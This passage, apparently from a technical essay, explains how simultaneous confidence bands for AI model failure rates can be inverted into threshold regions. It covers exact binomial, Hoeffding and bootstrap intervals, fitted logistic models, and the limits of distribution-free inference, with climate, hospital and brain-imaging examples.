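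Both statements about D are true. The protection prevents false statements about failure rates, but it doesn't prevent a developer from choosing a self-serving threshold. In the example, a developer could choose 41% after the test and correctly announce, with 95% confidence, that all six kinds are below it. Readers who have the whole band can apply a stricter threshold themselves.

Being able to choose the threshold after seeing the data also helps when the measurements may be biased. Telschow and colleagues point out that regions for a threshold c assume errors that average zero, and propose using c + Δ and c − Δ when a systematic error could be as large as Δ. Even if the evaluator had not planned for this, a reader who suspects that the labels are off by up to two percentage points could call a kind of input "at least 10%" only if the lower end of its confidence interval reaches 12%, and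 "below 10%" only if the upper end is under 8%.

Bayesian methods give probabilities conditional on the observed data, so an analyst can choose one threshold after seeing the data and still quote the probability. For example, the R package *excursions*, based on work by Bolin and Lindgren, finds a region where, with say 95% probability, an unknown function exceeds a given threshold at every point. But this probability depends on having a correct model of the whole function, usually a Gaussian one. The 95% also applies to each threshold separately, so the probability that regions for several thresholds are all correct can be lower.

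### Coverage given the threshold that was picked

The band's 95% guarantee holds on average over all possible outcomes of the evaluation. The regions at 20% may be right less than 95% of the time among just the evaluations in which someone picks 20%.

Suppose that all six kinds have true failure rates just under 20%. The evaluator reports the regions at 10% by default, but switches to 20% whenever the inner region at 20% contains any kind. Every report at 20% is then wrong, because no kind fails that often. The guarantee still holds, because these reports occur in at most 5% of evaluations, but a reader who sees one has no 95% assurance that it is correct.

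If the evaluator picks threshold c with probability p, the regions are wrong in at most 5%/p of the evaluations in which c is picked. This bound is 10% for a threshold picked half the time, and it guarantees nothing for one picked in 5% of evaluations or fewer. Selective publication has the same effect. If many evaluators test models for which no kind of input has a failure rate above the threshold, and publish only when the inner region is not empty, then every published inner region is wrong.

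An evaluator can keep 95% coverage by choosing the threshold from one set of prompts and computing the regions from a second set, drawn independently. Given the first set, the threshold is a fixed number, so the coverage holds whatever threshold was chosen. The evaluator can therefore use regions designed for a threshold fixed in advance, which are narrower than those that allow for a threshold chosen from the same data.

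If the total number of prompts is limited, splitting them widens the margin of error. With 500 of the 1,000 prompts per kind left for the second stage, the margin around a 10% threshold is about 3.2 percentage points, compared with about 2.5 for a suitable band that uses all 1,000. The band is therefore better for someone who only wants the freedom to choose the threshold. But evaluators of AI models can often generate another few thousand prompts easily, an option that climate scientists with 29 years of data do not have.

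### Choices that a band does not protect

A band applies to one failure rate function, one set of inputs and one confidence level. If the evaluator changes any of these after looking at the results, the inversion theorem no longer applies. The table lists common choices and gives a fix for those the band does not protect.

| Choice made after seeing the data | Protected? | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| One or more thresholds, or a threshold for each kind | Yes | |
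| Whether to look for high rates, low rates or a range | Yes | |
| Which kinds to mention | Yes | |
| Confidence level | No | Claim only the lowest level considered |
| Definition of a failure | No | Split the 5% over definitions listed in advance |
| Features that define the kinds | No | Build one band over all candidate kinds |
| New inputs | No | Reserve part of the 5% and test new prompts |
| Smoothing of a fitted curve | No | Split the 5% over listed settings, or choose on other data |

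Fresh data repair every unprotected choice in the table, as long as the evaluator makes all the choices before looking at the new results. When fresh data are not available, the other repairs often have only small drawbacks.

Lowering the confidence level from 95% to 90% reduces the margin of the example's band from 5.2 points to 4.9, so the upper end of kind B's interval drops from 10.2% to 9.9%, below a 10% threshold. An evaluator who sees this may be tempted to switch to 90%. If 95% and 90% are the only levels considered, the chance of a false report is at most 10%, because whenever the 90% band contains the true failure rates, the wider 95% band does too. The evaluator can therefore claim 90% confidence for the whole procedure, but not 95%, even in cases where the 95% band was enough. An evaluator who keeps lowering the level until B passes has no useful guarantee.

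A reply that is correct but rude may or may not count as a failure, and each definition of failure has its own failure rate function. If the evaluator lists k definitions in advance and builds a band for each with an error probability of 5%/k, the chance that any of the bands is wrong is at most 5%, even though they all use the same outputs. The evaluator may then choose both the definition and the threshold after seeing the data. In the example, the margin grows from 5.2 points with one definition to 5.7 with three and 6.2 with ten. A definition invented after reading the outputs must be tested on new outputs from new prompts, and relabelling the same outputs is not enough, because the evaluator might, for instance, have excluded exactly those borderline cases that made kind D look bad.

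An evaluator who groups prompts by topic, then by language, then by length will probably find some group with a high observed failure rate. To account for this search, the evaluator can list the groupings and build one confidence band for all of their groups. Six topics, four languages and five length ranges make 15 groups. If each contains at least 1,000 independent prompts, a margin of 5.7 points covers them all, even if the groups overlap. The method of Reeve and colleagues can search a much richer family of groups, but only at a threshold fixed in advance.

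**Inputs.** The evaluator may drop kinds from the report, since a band that is right for all six kinds is right for any two of them, but the margin must stay at 5.2 points. A band built for two kinds would have a margin of only 4.7 points, which would be too narrow for E and F if the evaluator chose them because their observed rates were the highest. Adding a kind is harder because the original band doesn't cover it. The evaluator can plan for this by allowing a 4% chance of error for the six planned kinds and reserving 1% for an addition. This widens the margin for the six from 5.2 to 5.3 points, and a seventh kind tested on 1,000 new prompts has a margin of 5.1 points.

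When the evaluator fits a curve to failure rates across prompt lengths, light smoothing may show a narrow peak that heavy smoothing removes. Each setting gives a different band, and choosing the one with the most dramatic peak has the same effect as choosing among preset thresholds. The evaluator can split the 5% error allowance over a list of settings, if each band has the right coverage on its own, or choose the setting on one half of the data and compute the band on the other. Reeve and colleagues prove that the limit on how fast the function can change must come from outside the data. Without that limit, no method with their guarantee can do better than one that ignores the data. Isotonic selection can replace the limit with the assumption that the failure rate only rises as a feature increases.

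The number of prompts can also be chosen after seeing the data. An evaluator who keeps adding prompts until a kind of prompt enters the inner region needs a band designed for such stopping rules or for adaptive sampling.

### What the freedom costs

Ren and colleagues computed the multipliers for both methods on the climate maps at 90% confidence. The multiplier was about 3.8 for the band and about 3.0 for the regions for a 2°C threshold, so the band's margins are about 27% wider. (The paper says "around 127%" larger, but that is the ratio of the two multipliers.) Offsetting this difference would take about 1.6 times as many years of data.

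The conclusions barely changed. Both methods put the Rocky Mountains and the Sierra Madre Occidental in Mexico in the inner region for summer warming of at least 2°C. The band also supports statements at other thresholds, for example that the climate model projects less than 3°C of warming for most of the United States. The single-threshold method would have required a separate analysis for that statement, with its own chance of error. Part of the gap between 3.8 and 3.0 may also be due to the single-threshold method's low coverage in samples this small.

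Allowing for every possible threshold also makes coverage higher than necessary when only a few thresholds matter. When Ren and colleagues checked the regions at only five thresholds, coverage in their simulated curves and surfaces was around 98%, above the 95% target. An evaluator who knew in advance that only those five thresholds mattered could have used narrower margins. In one of these simulations, coverage rose as fewer thresholds were checked, from 95.96% for the band itself to 96.74% for the regions at 1,000 thresholds and 97.32% for the regions at 50.

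With fewer thresholds, a wrong band is more likely to give correct regions at all of them, because its error can fall between thresholds, as in the earlier example of kind E. How often that happens depends on how the errors at different inputs are correlated. For predictions from a fitted regression, coverage at five thresholds was only about one percentage point above the band's for linear regression and two points for logistic regression. Ren and colleagues attribute this small difference to strong correlation between the estimates. If a fitted curve is too high at one input, it is usually too high at nearby inputs as well, so the error covers a range of failure rates that is likely to include one of the thresholds.

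Estimates for separate kinds of request are not correlated in this way when each kind has its own prompts. An evaluator with cells like A to F who uses only a few thresholds therefore probably loses more precision by using a full band than one who fits a regression. An evaluator who can name those few thresholds in advance does not need a full band. The main theorem of Telschow and colleagues covers any list of thresholds, and in large samples the multiplier only has to allow for errors at inputs whose true value equals a listed threshold. The multiplier grows with the length of the list, up to the value needed for a full band.

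### Regions that tolerate a share of errors

Both kinds of region aim to contain no mistakes. This is a strict standard with thousands of inputs, because a single misplaced input makes the whole statement false. *Spatial Confidence Regions for Excursion Sets with False Discovery Rate Control* (Ryu, Maullin-Sapey and colleagues, 2025) relaxes it for brain images by controlling the false discovery rate, the expected share of false assertions among all those made. Applying this rate to excursion sets is an older idea. *Spatio-temporal exceedance locations and confidence regions* (2013) cites a 2012 framework for controlling false discoveries when looking for places above a threshold.

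Ryu and colleagues fix a threshold c and compute a p-value at every location for the hypothesis that the true value there is at most c. They apply the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to these m p-values, which finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest is at most k × 5%/m. The k locations with the smallest p-values form the inner region. To find locations below the threshold, they run tests in the opposite direction, and the outer region consists of the locations that these tests do not reject.

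The gain can be large when there are many inputs. Suppose an evaluator tests 600 kinds of request against a 10% threshold, with 1,000 prompts each. To avoid any false entry in the inner region with 95% confidence, a simple correction requires a p-value below 0.0083%, or an observed failure rate of about 13.6%. If the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure selects 100 kinds, the p-value cutoff rises to 0.83%, or an observed rate of about 12.3%. In exchange, the evaluator should expect about five of the 100 to be false entries.

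Ryu and colleagues refine the standard procedure in two ways. When the threshold is high, most locations are below it, and the standard procedure is more cautious than necessary when searching for them. Ryu and colleagues therefore first estimate how many locations are not below the threshold and adjust the cut-off accordingly, which helps if the tests reject at least 62.5% of locations. They also search for locations above and below the threshold in one procedure. A location cannot be both, so at least half of the hypotheses are true. For a combined false discovery rate of 5%, they can therefore run the procedure at 10%.

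The standard procedure requires a form of positive dependence between the p-values, an assumption that Ryu and colleagues consider reasonable for brain images. The combined version does not strictly satisfy this assumption, because a location's two p-values move in opposite directions, but Ryu and colleagues report that this had little effect on the error rate in simulations.

In AI evaluation, a list like this suits triage. If engineers will look into each of the 100 kinds anyway, five false alarms waste some time but do little other harm. The list is much less suited to deciding which kinds are safe enough to release, since the expected 5% of mistakes could include the most harmful kind. The guarantee also does not apply to parts of the list. If ten of the 100 kinds are medical, all five mistakes might be among them. With a band, the evaluator could pick out those ten afterwards and keep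 the same confidence.

The threshold has to be fixed in advance here too, because the p-values measure the evidence against one value of c. An evaluator who tries several thresholds and reports the longest list has no guarantee that only 5% of its entries are wrong on average. With six kinds of request, there is little reason to take that risk. At 10%, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure would place D, E and F above the threshold and A and B below it, as the six separate tests did, and leave C undecided.

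## Building the band from failure counts and fitted models

The regions have exactly the same coverage as the band used to build them, so the evaluator needs a band that contains the failure rate function in at least 95% of evaluations. For separate kinds of request, such as A to F, the evaluator can build this band from failure counts alone, and its coverage holds at any sample size. For features such as prompt length, the evaluator has to fit a model, and the coverage then depends on the amount of data and on whether the model has the right shape.

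### A margin that works for any failure rate

The margin of 5.2 points in the example comes from two inequalities. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the average of n independent outcomes, each between 0 and 1, is likely to fall from its expected value. Let μ̂ be the observed failure rate on n independently drawn prompts of one kind, and μ the true rate. For any margin t,

P( |μ̂ − μ| ≥ t ) ≤ 2 exp(−2nt²).

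The right side does not contain μ, so the evaluator can calculate it without knowing the true rate. The second inequality, the union bound, extends this to K kinds. It states that the chance of at least one of several errors is no more than the sum of their separate chances. The probability that any of the K observed rates is off by t or more is therefore at most 2K exp(−2nt²). Setting this equal to the permitted error α and solving for t gives

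t = √( ln(2K/α) / (2n) ).

With 1,000 prompts of each of six kinds and α = 0.05, ln(2K/α) is ln(240), or 5.48. Dividing by 2,000 and taking the square root gives 0.052.

Prompts of the same kind must be independent of one another, and prompts written from one template usually aren't. Errors for different kinds can depend on each other in any way, because the union bound doesn't require independence. Hoeffding's inequality also covers graded outcomes, such as a harm score between 0 and 1, and μ is then the average score.

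The number of kinds has little effect on the margin if each kind keeps its 1,000 prompts. With 600 kinds instead of six, the margin grows only from 5.2 to 7.1 points. The margin grows much more if the evaluator divides a fixed number of prompts among more kinds. With the same 6,000 prompts divided among 60 kinds, each kind gets 100 and the margin is 19.7 points.

Using the same margin for every kind makes the band wider than necessary at low failure rates. With 1,000 prompts, the standard error at a 50% failure rate is 1.6 points, so the margin is 3.3 standard errors. At 2%, the standard error is 0.44 points, so the same margin is almost 12 standard errors. The band is too wide even in the worst case, when all six kinds have a true rate of 50%. The chance of any error would then be about 0.6%, compared with the permitted 5%.

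### Exact intervals for the six kinds

When each output simply passes or fails, the number of failures has a binomial distribution, and the evaluator can use that distribution directly. The resulting interval is known as the exact or Clopper–Pearson interval. To share the 5% among six kinds, the evaluator allows each interval an error of 0.83%, or 0.42% at each end:

- The lower end is the failure rate at which the observed count or a higher one would occur with probability 0.42%.
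- The upper end is the failure rate at which the observed count or a lower one would occur with probability 0.42%.

Kind D had 140 failures in 1,000 prompts, which gives an interval of 11.2% to 17.1% for its true failure rate. If the true rate were 11.2%, there would be about a 0.42% chance of 140 or more failures, and if it were 17.1%, there would be about the same chance of 140 or fewer.

The coverage follows from the definition. Suppose a kind's true rate is p. The lower end of its interval exceeds p only if the count is so high that, at rate p, the probability of a count at least that high is below 0.42%. Together, such counts have a probability below 0.42%. The same argument applies to the upper end, so each interval misses its true rate at most 0.83% of the time. By the union bound, the probability that any of the six intervals misses is at most 5%. This argument uses no approximation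 and holds for any number of prompts.

| Kind | Failures | Hoeffding band | Exact band | c = 5% | c = 10% | c = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 0% to 7.2% | 1.0% to 3.5% | below | below | below |
| B | 50 | 0% to 10.2% | 3.4% to 7.1% | undecided | below | below |
| C | 90 | 3.8% to 14.2% | 6.8% to 11.6% | inner | undecided | below |
| D | 140 | 8.8% to 19.2% | 11.2% to 17.1% | inner | inner | below |
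| E | 220 | 16.8% to 27.2% | 18.6% to 25.6% | inner | inner | undecided |
| F | 350 | 29.8% to 40.2% | 31.1% to 39.1% | inner | inner | inner |

The verdicts in the last three columns come from the exact band. At a 10% threshold, the inner region gains D and now contains D, E and F, while the outer region loses B and now contains C to F. Only C remains undecided. Over the three thresholds, the number of undecided verdicts falls from seven to three, with no extra prompts. To show that C's failure rate is below 10%, the evaluator would need about 6,300 prompts of that kind if the observed rate stayed at 9%.

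An exact interval always lies inside the Hoeffding interval for the same count and error allowance, because Hoeffding's inequality puts an upper bound on the binomial probabilities that the exact interval uses directly. An evaluator who calculated the Hoeffding band first can therefore switch to the exact band, even after seeing the results, and still claim 95% confidence.

### Are exact intervals too cautious?

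Exact intervals have a reputation for being wider than necessary. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, compared several kinds of interval on 80,000 simulated evaluations of a language model, with 3 to 100 questions each and true accuracies spread evenly between 0 and 100%. With 100 questions, the usual interval, the observed accuracy plus or minus 1.96 estimated standard errors, contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, against a target of 95%. Bootstrap intervals also fell short of the target. Exact intervals were indeed too wide. The Wilson interval, which uses the standard error at each candidate rate instead of at the observed one, and a Bayesian interval with a uniform prior both came close to the target, and Bowyer and colleagues recommend either one.

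Their recommendation is sensible for a single accuracy figure, but I-shaped risks at the extremes matter more for a band.

The Wilson interval's error probability has narrow spikes where the true rate is very close to 0% or 100%. An average over all true rates hides these spikes, but a band has to work for whatever rates the six kinds have.

Suppose the evaluator uses Wilson intervals with the same error allowance of 0.83% per kind. After one failure in 1,000 prompts, the lower end of the interval is 0.0113%. If the true rate is just below that, 10.7% of evaluations will have at least one failure and so produce an interval wholly above the true rate. That is about 13 times the allowed error. These errors only affect verdicts at very low thresholds, here around 0.01%, so many evaluators could accept them. But they could not claim 95% coverage for every threshold, which exact intervals would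 allow.

No type of interval can make up for very small cells. Bowyer and colleagues note that FrontierMath, a benchmark of about 300 difficult mathematics problems, has 23 categories, some with fewer than three problems. If a model solves both problems in a category of two, its failure rate in that category has an interval of 0% to 97% in an exact 95% band over all 23 categories.

### When failures are rare

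For severe failures, an evaluator may only want to show that each kind fails less often than some low threshold c. The whole 5% can then go to the upper ends of the intervals. If a kind's true failure rate were c, all n prompts would pass with probability (1 − c)^n. After a test with no failures, the evaluator can certify all K kinds as below c if this probability is less than α/K, which requires about

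n ≈ ln(K/α) / c

prompts of each kind. For six kinds, ln(K/α) is 4.79. Certifying them below 1% takes 477 prompts per kind, and certifying them below 0.1% takes about 4,800. An evaluator who also wants lower ends, so as to have a full band, needs 546 prompts per kind at 1%.

Exact intervals matter most here, because with Hoeffding's inequality the required number of prompts grows with 1/c² instead of 1/c. Certifying six kinds with Hoeffding's inequality would take about 24,000 prompts per kind at 1% and about 2.4 million at 0.1%. The number of kinds again has little effect on how many prompts each one needs. With 600 kinds instead of six, the exact method needs 935 prompts per kind at 1%.

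These are minimum numbers because they assume that the model never fails during the test. Suppose every kind has a true failure rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the 1% threshold. With 477 prompts per kind, each kind still has a 38% chance of at least one failure, and all six pass in only 6% of evaluations. With 1,000 prompts per kind, a kind can have two failures and still pass, and all six pass in 61% of evaluations. With 2,000, a kind can have nine, and all six almost always pass. It therefore makes sense to plan for about four times the minimum, and the evaluator has to fix the number in advance.

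### Why the bootstrap fails after a perfect score

The bootstrap estimates sampling error by resampling the data. The analyst draws from the observed outcomes with replacement to make a new data set of the same size, recalculates the estimate, and repeats this many times. The spread of the recalculated estimates approximates the sampling error.

If all 1,000 outputs for one kind pass, every resample consists of 1,000 passes, no matter how many resamples are drawn. Every recalculated failure rate is therefore 0%, and the bootstrap interval runs from 0% to 0%. As Bowyer and colleagues note, the usual interval also has zero width, because its estimated standard error, √(μ̂(1 − μ̂)/n), is zero. The exact interval in a band for six kinds runs from 0% to 0.55%.

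When a kind of input has no failures in the test, its bootstrap interval has zero width, and inverting that interval would place the kind below every positive threshold, even one in a million. A kind with a true failure rate of 0.1% has no failures in 37% of tests of 1,000 prompts. With six such kinds, at least one gets a zero-width interval in 94% of evaluations, so a supposed 95% band would be wrong at least that often. One failure in 1,000 prompts does not fully solve the problem, because the upper end of a simple bootstrap interval, which takes percentiles of the recalculated rates, is then 0.4%, compared with 0.76% for the exact interval.

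### A band for a fitted failure rate

Exact intervals need a reasonable number of prompts in each cell, which is impossible when the input is a combination of length, language and conversation history. The evaluator can instead fit a logistic regression, which models the log-odds of failure as a weighted sum of the features:

ln( μ(x) / (1 − μ(x)) ) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …

Ren and colleagues build a simultaneous band for such a model by bootstrapping its largest standardised error:

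1. Fit the model to the data. At each input on a grid, record the estimated log-odds η̂(x) and their standard error se(x).
2. Resample the prompts with replacement, keeping each prompt's features together with its outcome, and refit the model. Record the new log-odds η̂*(x) and standard error se*(x) at each input on the grid.
3. Calculate |η̂*(x) − η̂(x)| / se*(x) at each input and keep only the largest value.
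4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, for example 1,000, and let a be the 95th percentile of the largest values.
5. Form the band η̂(x) ± a · se(x), and convert both ends from log-odds to probabilities.

Keeping the largest standardised error in step 3 makes the band simultaneous, because if that error is at most a, so is the error at every other input. The conversion in step 5 preserves coverage, because probability rises with log-odds, and it keeps the band between 0% and 100%. At an input with an estimated failure rate of 10%, a standard error of 0.15 on the log-odds scale and a multiplier of 3, the band runs from 6.6% to 14.8%, extending further above the estimate than below it, as it should for a low rate.

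This method also needs no separate correction for each input. Estimation errors at neighbouring inputs are closely related because they all come from the same few coefficients. With seven coefficients and a large sample, a multiplier of about 3.75 is enough for all possible inputs at once. Dividing the 5% equally among 10,000 inputs would require a multiplier of about 4.56.

Ren and colleagues tested the method on simulated data with two features, using a logistic regression with seven coefficients and a grid of 10,000 inputs. Across 5,000 runs, the band's coverage was near 95% even with 100 observations. In a related test with linear regression and 300 observations, coverage stayed between 94.6% and 95.2% as the grid grew from 25 inputs to 6,400.

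These results are encouraging for common failures but are little evidence about rare ones, because the coefficients in the logistic simulation imply true probabilities between about 11% and 88% on the grid. If a model has a separate coefficient for kind A and kind A has no failures, the fitted log-odds for A tend to minus infinity. Even with three failures of kind A, about 5% of resamples contain none of them, and the refit breaks down in the same way. The evaluator could use exact intervals for the kinds with rare failures and a fitted model for the rest, dividing the 5% allowed error probability between the two parts.

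### Risk profiles of 5,451 patients

The hospital example shows how useful such a model can be when there are few direct observations. Ren and colleagues used records of 5,451 patients admitted to one hospital system between February and June 2020, of whom only 170 were in hospital for COVID-19.

In the fitted model, COVID multiplied the odds of a severe outcome (intensive care or death) by 4.08 for patients who did not take statins, enough to raise a 25% risk to about 58%. Statins multiplied the odds by 0.78 in patients without COVID. The estimated further factor for statins in patients with COVID was 0.51, but its 95% interval (0.25 to 1.05) just included 1, which would mean no extra effect. Each year of age raised the odds by about 2%.

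Ren and colleagues then built the band for men with five chronic conditions, at ages from 20 to 100 in steps of 0.1 years, with and without COVID and with and without statins. The resulting 3,204 patient profiles were more than half the number of actual patients. The researchers inverted the band at 40%, 50% and 60% to get a range of ages at each threshold for each combination of COVID and statin status. If the odds rise 2% a year, a patient whose estimated risk is 40% would reach 50% about 20 years later, so the choice of threshold can move the age limit by decades.

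The 95% confidence depends on the model being correct, which is a strong assumption. The model allows the effect of statins to depend on COVID status, but it assumes that each year of age multiplies the odds by the same factor at every age, with or without COVID. There are only 170 COVID patients, spread over all ages and conditions, so the data probably could not reveal a moderate departure from this.

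### A wrong model gives a band around the wrong curve

As the data grow, logistic regression converges to whichever of its possible curves best fits the true failure rates. If the true failure curve is not one of these, the band narrows around the best-fitting curve instead of the true one.

Suppose an evaluator tests equal numbers of short, medium and long prompts, coded 0, 1 and 2, whose true failure rates are 5%, 20% and 5%. The evaluator fits a logistic regression with a single slope for length. Because the true rates are symmetric, the best fit has zero slope and a constant failure rate of 10%. With 1,000 prompts of each length, the band for medium prompts runs from about 9% to 11%. If the threshold is 15%, the evaluator would assert with "95% confidence" that the failure rate for medium prompts is below the threshold, although the true rate is 20%.

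More data make this worse, because the band shrinks towards 10% and the probability that it contains all three true rates falls to zero. The bootstrap cannot detect the problem, because step 3 compares each refitted curve with the original fitted curve, and both have the same wrong shape. The bootstrap therefore measures how much the fit varies between samples, but not how far the best fit is from the true rates.

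With a separate cell for each length, the evaluator would have seen the peak. If 200 of the 1,000 medium prompts failed, an exact band over three cells would put their failure rate between 17% and 23%, well above the fitted 9% to 11%. An evaluator can check any fitted model by grouping the prompts into a few broad cells and comparing each cell's exact interval with the average fitted rate in that cell. But a model can pass this check and still be wrong within a cell. In the juggling problem, for example, a curve that rises steadily with the fraction of blue balls could match the cell averages but miss the spike at 2/7.

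Adding a squared term for length would fix the example, because three coefficients can match three rates exactly. In general, a more flexible model has a smaller shape error but a wider band, and the evaluator rarely knows how much flexibility is enough. Using the same data to choose the flexibility also affects coverage. If the evaluator can collect enough prompts per cell, cells are safer, although they give only an average rate for each cell.

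### Bootstrap bands on brain scans

The most thorough test of bootstrap bands for this purpose comes from brain imaging. *Simultaneous confidence regions for image excursion sets* compares six versions of the bootstrap in 640 simulated settings, with 1,000 runs of each. Each scan measures every location, so an evaluator would have data of the same form if, for example, 30 testers each scored a model on the same 200 tasks.

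The best version, the Rademacher multiplier bootstrap-t, differs in two ways from the multiplier bootstrap used for the climate maps. It randomly flips the sign of each scan's residuals instead of multiplying them by a normal random number, and it recalculates the standard deviation at every location for each resample. Versions that kept the original standard deviation took about half the computing time, but their bands were often too narrow with 60 scans or fewer. Ordinary resampling with a recalculated standard deviation made the bands too wide. With ten scans and noise prone to extreme values, its average multiplier was 33, compared with 9 for the sign-flipping version.

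*Simultaneous confidence regions for image excursion sets* then tests the best version on realistic noise from scans of 198 healthy people at rest. Resting scans should show no systematic response to a task, so the study could add the average response of 4,000 people in a real task to every scan and treat it as the known true signal. For sample sizes of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50, the study drew 1,000 samples and built a band from each. Coverage was close to 95% at every size. Because a single scan has more than 200,000 locations, this is strong evidence that the method can handle a very large number of related measurements.

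The evidence for this bootstrap is weaker when the data are pass-or-fail. In simulations, it had mild to moderate undercoverage when the noise was strongly skewed, for example when it came from a chi-squared distribution with five degrees of freedom. A single pass-or-fail outcome is more skewed than that distribution whenever the failure rate is below about 23%. Averaging over prompts reduces the skew, but this takes many prompts when the failure rate is 1%. If a kind of request has no failures, all its residuals are zero, so flipping their signs changes nothing. For separate kinds of request, the evaluator has no reason to use this bootstrap instead of exact intervals.

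### Software

The R package *SCoRES* does both parts of the work. Version 0.1.2, which Yu, Schwartzman and colleagues (2025) released on 17 November, builds bands for linear and logistic regression, for curves measured over time and for maps. For a logistic regression, the user supplies the data, a formula and a grid of inputs. By default, the package draws 1,000 bootstrap samples and returns the estimated probabilities with the lower and upper curves of a 95% band. The default level for maps is 90%, so users should check the level before comparing results.

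Another function, `scb_to_cs`, turns a band into inner and outer regions at any list of thresholds, for high rates, low rates or ranges. The package's listed methods do not include exact binomial intervals, but an evaluator can calculate the six intervals for A to F in any statistics program and pass their endpoints to this function. A spreadsheet would work as well for six kinds. The package is more useful for fitted curves with thousands of inputs, where its plots show the regions at several thresholds together.

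The regression functions resample individual rows, which treats the prompts as independent. If some prompts share a template or source document, the resulting band will usually be too narrow.

If the user supplies a true curve, `scb_to_cs` also reports whether the regions are correct at the chosen thresholds. Yu and colleagues include this option for simulations, and evaluators can use it to test a bootstrap band before relying on it. They can simulate results for the planned number of prompts, using failure rates like those they expect, and count how often the regions are correct. For a model that fails on 1% of prompts or fewer, this test would be more informative than published simulations with failure rates above 10%.

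## What smoothness assumptions do, and what is possible without them

The exact band for kinds A to F covers only average failure rates, so it needs no assumption about how failure rates vary within a kind. An evaluator who wants to know how often the model fails on one particular prompt, or at one exact level of difficulty, needs a band for individual inputs. Most prompts appear in a test once or never, and after one pass, an exact 95% interval for a prompt's failure rate runs from 0% to 97.5%. The evaluator therefore has to use results from similar prompts, which works only if similar prompts have similar failure rates.

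### How smoothness limits the bias

Suppose the evaluator rates each prompt's difficulty from 0 to 1 before the test, and A to F are six bins of equal width on this scale. The failure rate function μ(x) is now the average failure rate on prompts of difficulty exactly x. The evaluator uses each bin's observed failure rate as the estimate of μ(x) at every difficulty x in that bin.

The observed rate can differ from the bin's true average by chance, and the margin of 5.2 points covers this error. But the bin's true average can also differ from μ(x), for example because the model fails less often on the easiest prompts in bin D than on the hardest ones. This difference is the bias, and testing more prompts from the same bins does not reduce it.

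A smoothness assumption limits the bias. The simplest one is the Lipschitz condition, under which the failure rate changes by at most L per unit of difficulty:

|μ(x) − μ(x′)| ≤ L · |x − x′|

Two difficulties in the same bin are at most 1/6 apart, so a bin's average differs from μ(x) by at most L/6 at any x in the bin. Adding L/6 to the margin gives a band that contains μ at every difficulty with 95% confidence, if the chosen L is large enough.

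If L is 0.5, the failure rate can change by at most 50 points across the whole scale, and the half-width grows from 5.2 to 13.6 points. If L is 2, the half-width grows to 38.6 points. At a 10% threshold, with the band for L = 0.5, only bin F is in the inner region and no difficulty can be cleared. The band for L = 2 leaves every difficulty undecided.

Narrower bins would reduce the bias, but each would contain fewer prompts. If the evaluator divides 6,000 prompts equally among K bins, the half-width is

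L/K + √( K ln(40K) / 12,000 ).

For L = 0.5, the best choice is 11 bins, which gives a half-width of 12.0 points. For L = 2, the best choice is 28 bins, which gives 19.9 points, about half of what six bins give. The evaluator therefore needs a value for L to choose the number of bins as well as to calculate the band.

More sophisticated methods cannot do much better. For measurements with normal noise at n evenly spaced inputs, Genovese and Wasserman prove in *Adaptive Confidence Bands* that any band valid for all functions with limit L has an average width of at least roughly (L ln n / n)^(1/3), times a constant that depends on the noise. Halving the width therefore takes about eight times as many prompts, compared with four times as many for the average of a bin.

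*Anti-concentration and honest, adaptive confidence bands* (2013) distinguishes two ways to deal with bias. One is to add an explicit bound on the bias, as above, which tends to make coverage higher than stated. The other is undersmoothing, which here would mean using narrower bins than would give the most accurate estimate. The bias then becomes negligible compared with the sampling error as the data grow, and the band needs no extra term. But whether the bins are narrow enough with 6,000 prompts still depends on L.

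### Failures that a random test misses

Suppose an AI model always fails on one narrow family of prompts, which makes up 0.1% of all prompts, and never fails on anything else. A test of 1,000 random prompts misses the whole family with probability

0.999^1000 ≈ 0.37.

In those 37% of evaluations, all 1,000 results are passes, as they would be for a model that never fails. The band is wrong if its upper curve is below 100% anywhere on the family. To keep 95% coverage, the upper curve must therefore reach 100% on the whole family in at least 86% of these evaluations.

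The evaluator does not know which prompts might form such a family, so the same requirement applies to every family of this size. Without assumptions about μ, the evaluator can therefore hardly ever clear a family that the test did not reach, even if the model never fails. Running each of the 1,000 prompts many times does not help, because none of them belongs to the family. Testing about 3,000 different prompts would reduce the chance of missing the family to 5%, but a family a tenth as common would need about 30,000 for the same chance.

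A band for averages does not have this problem. If the family makes up 0.1% of a kind and the kind has no other failures, the kind's average failure rate is 0.1%, which lies within the exact interval of 0% to 0.55% after 1,000 passes.

### Why more prompts are not enough

An evaluator might settle for intervals that are right for 95% of new prompts on average, instead of a band that is right for every prompt at once. Barber (2020), in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, shows that even this is impossible with narrow intervals under four conditions:

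- The evaluator draws prompts independently from one distribution.
- Each draw gives a single pass or fail.
- No prompt ever appears twice.
- The intervals must be valid whatever the failure rate function is.

Under these conditions, the interval for a new prompt must also contain that prompt's outcome, coded 0 for a pass and 1 for a failure, at least 95% of the time. With enough data, an interval for a failure rate of 50% would normally be narrow, but here it must usually include 0% or 100%.

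Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026) prove this in their textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* by comparing two populations. For example, suppose that every prompt in the first population fails at random half the time. The second population is a list of a billion prompts, about half of which always fail, while the rest never do. On that list, a prompt's failure rate equals its outcome, so a valid interval must contain the outcome 95% of the time.

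With one output per prompt, the evaluator can tell the two populations apart only if some prompt turns up twice. For 1,000 test prompts and one new prompt, the chance of a repeat is about 0.05%. The interval must therefore contain the outcome almost 95% of the time in the first population too. Because the list can be arbitrarily long, this rate must in fact be at least 95%.

Barber also calculates how wide the intervals must be. If every prompt has the same failure rate, 95% intervals must average at least 95 percentage points wide when that rate is 50%, 75 points when it is 10% and 20 points when it is 2%. These minimums do not depend on the number of prompts. Barber constructs intervals whose width approaches them as the data grow, so they cannot be much improved.

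If an evaluator runs each prompt many times, the second condition no longer holds, and the evaluator could easily distinguish the two populations. Intervals that are right for most new prompts can then be much narrower. A band meant to hold for every prompt would still have to allow for the family that the test missed.

The third condition separates continuous inputs from discrete ones. If there are only K possible inputs, Angelopoulos and colleagues apply Hoeffding's inequality to each one. Their intervals have 95% coverage on average over inputs, and their average width is at most about 3.8 · √(K/n), which shrinks to zero as the number of sampled prompts n grows. Prompts are technically discrete because they are finite strings of text, but there are far too many possible prompts for this to help.

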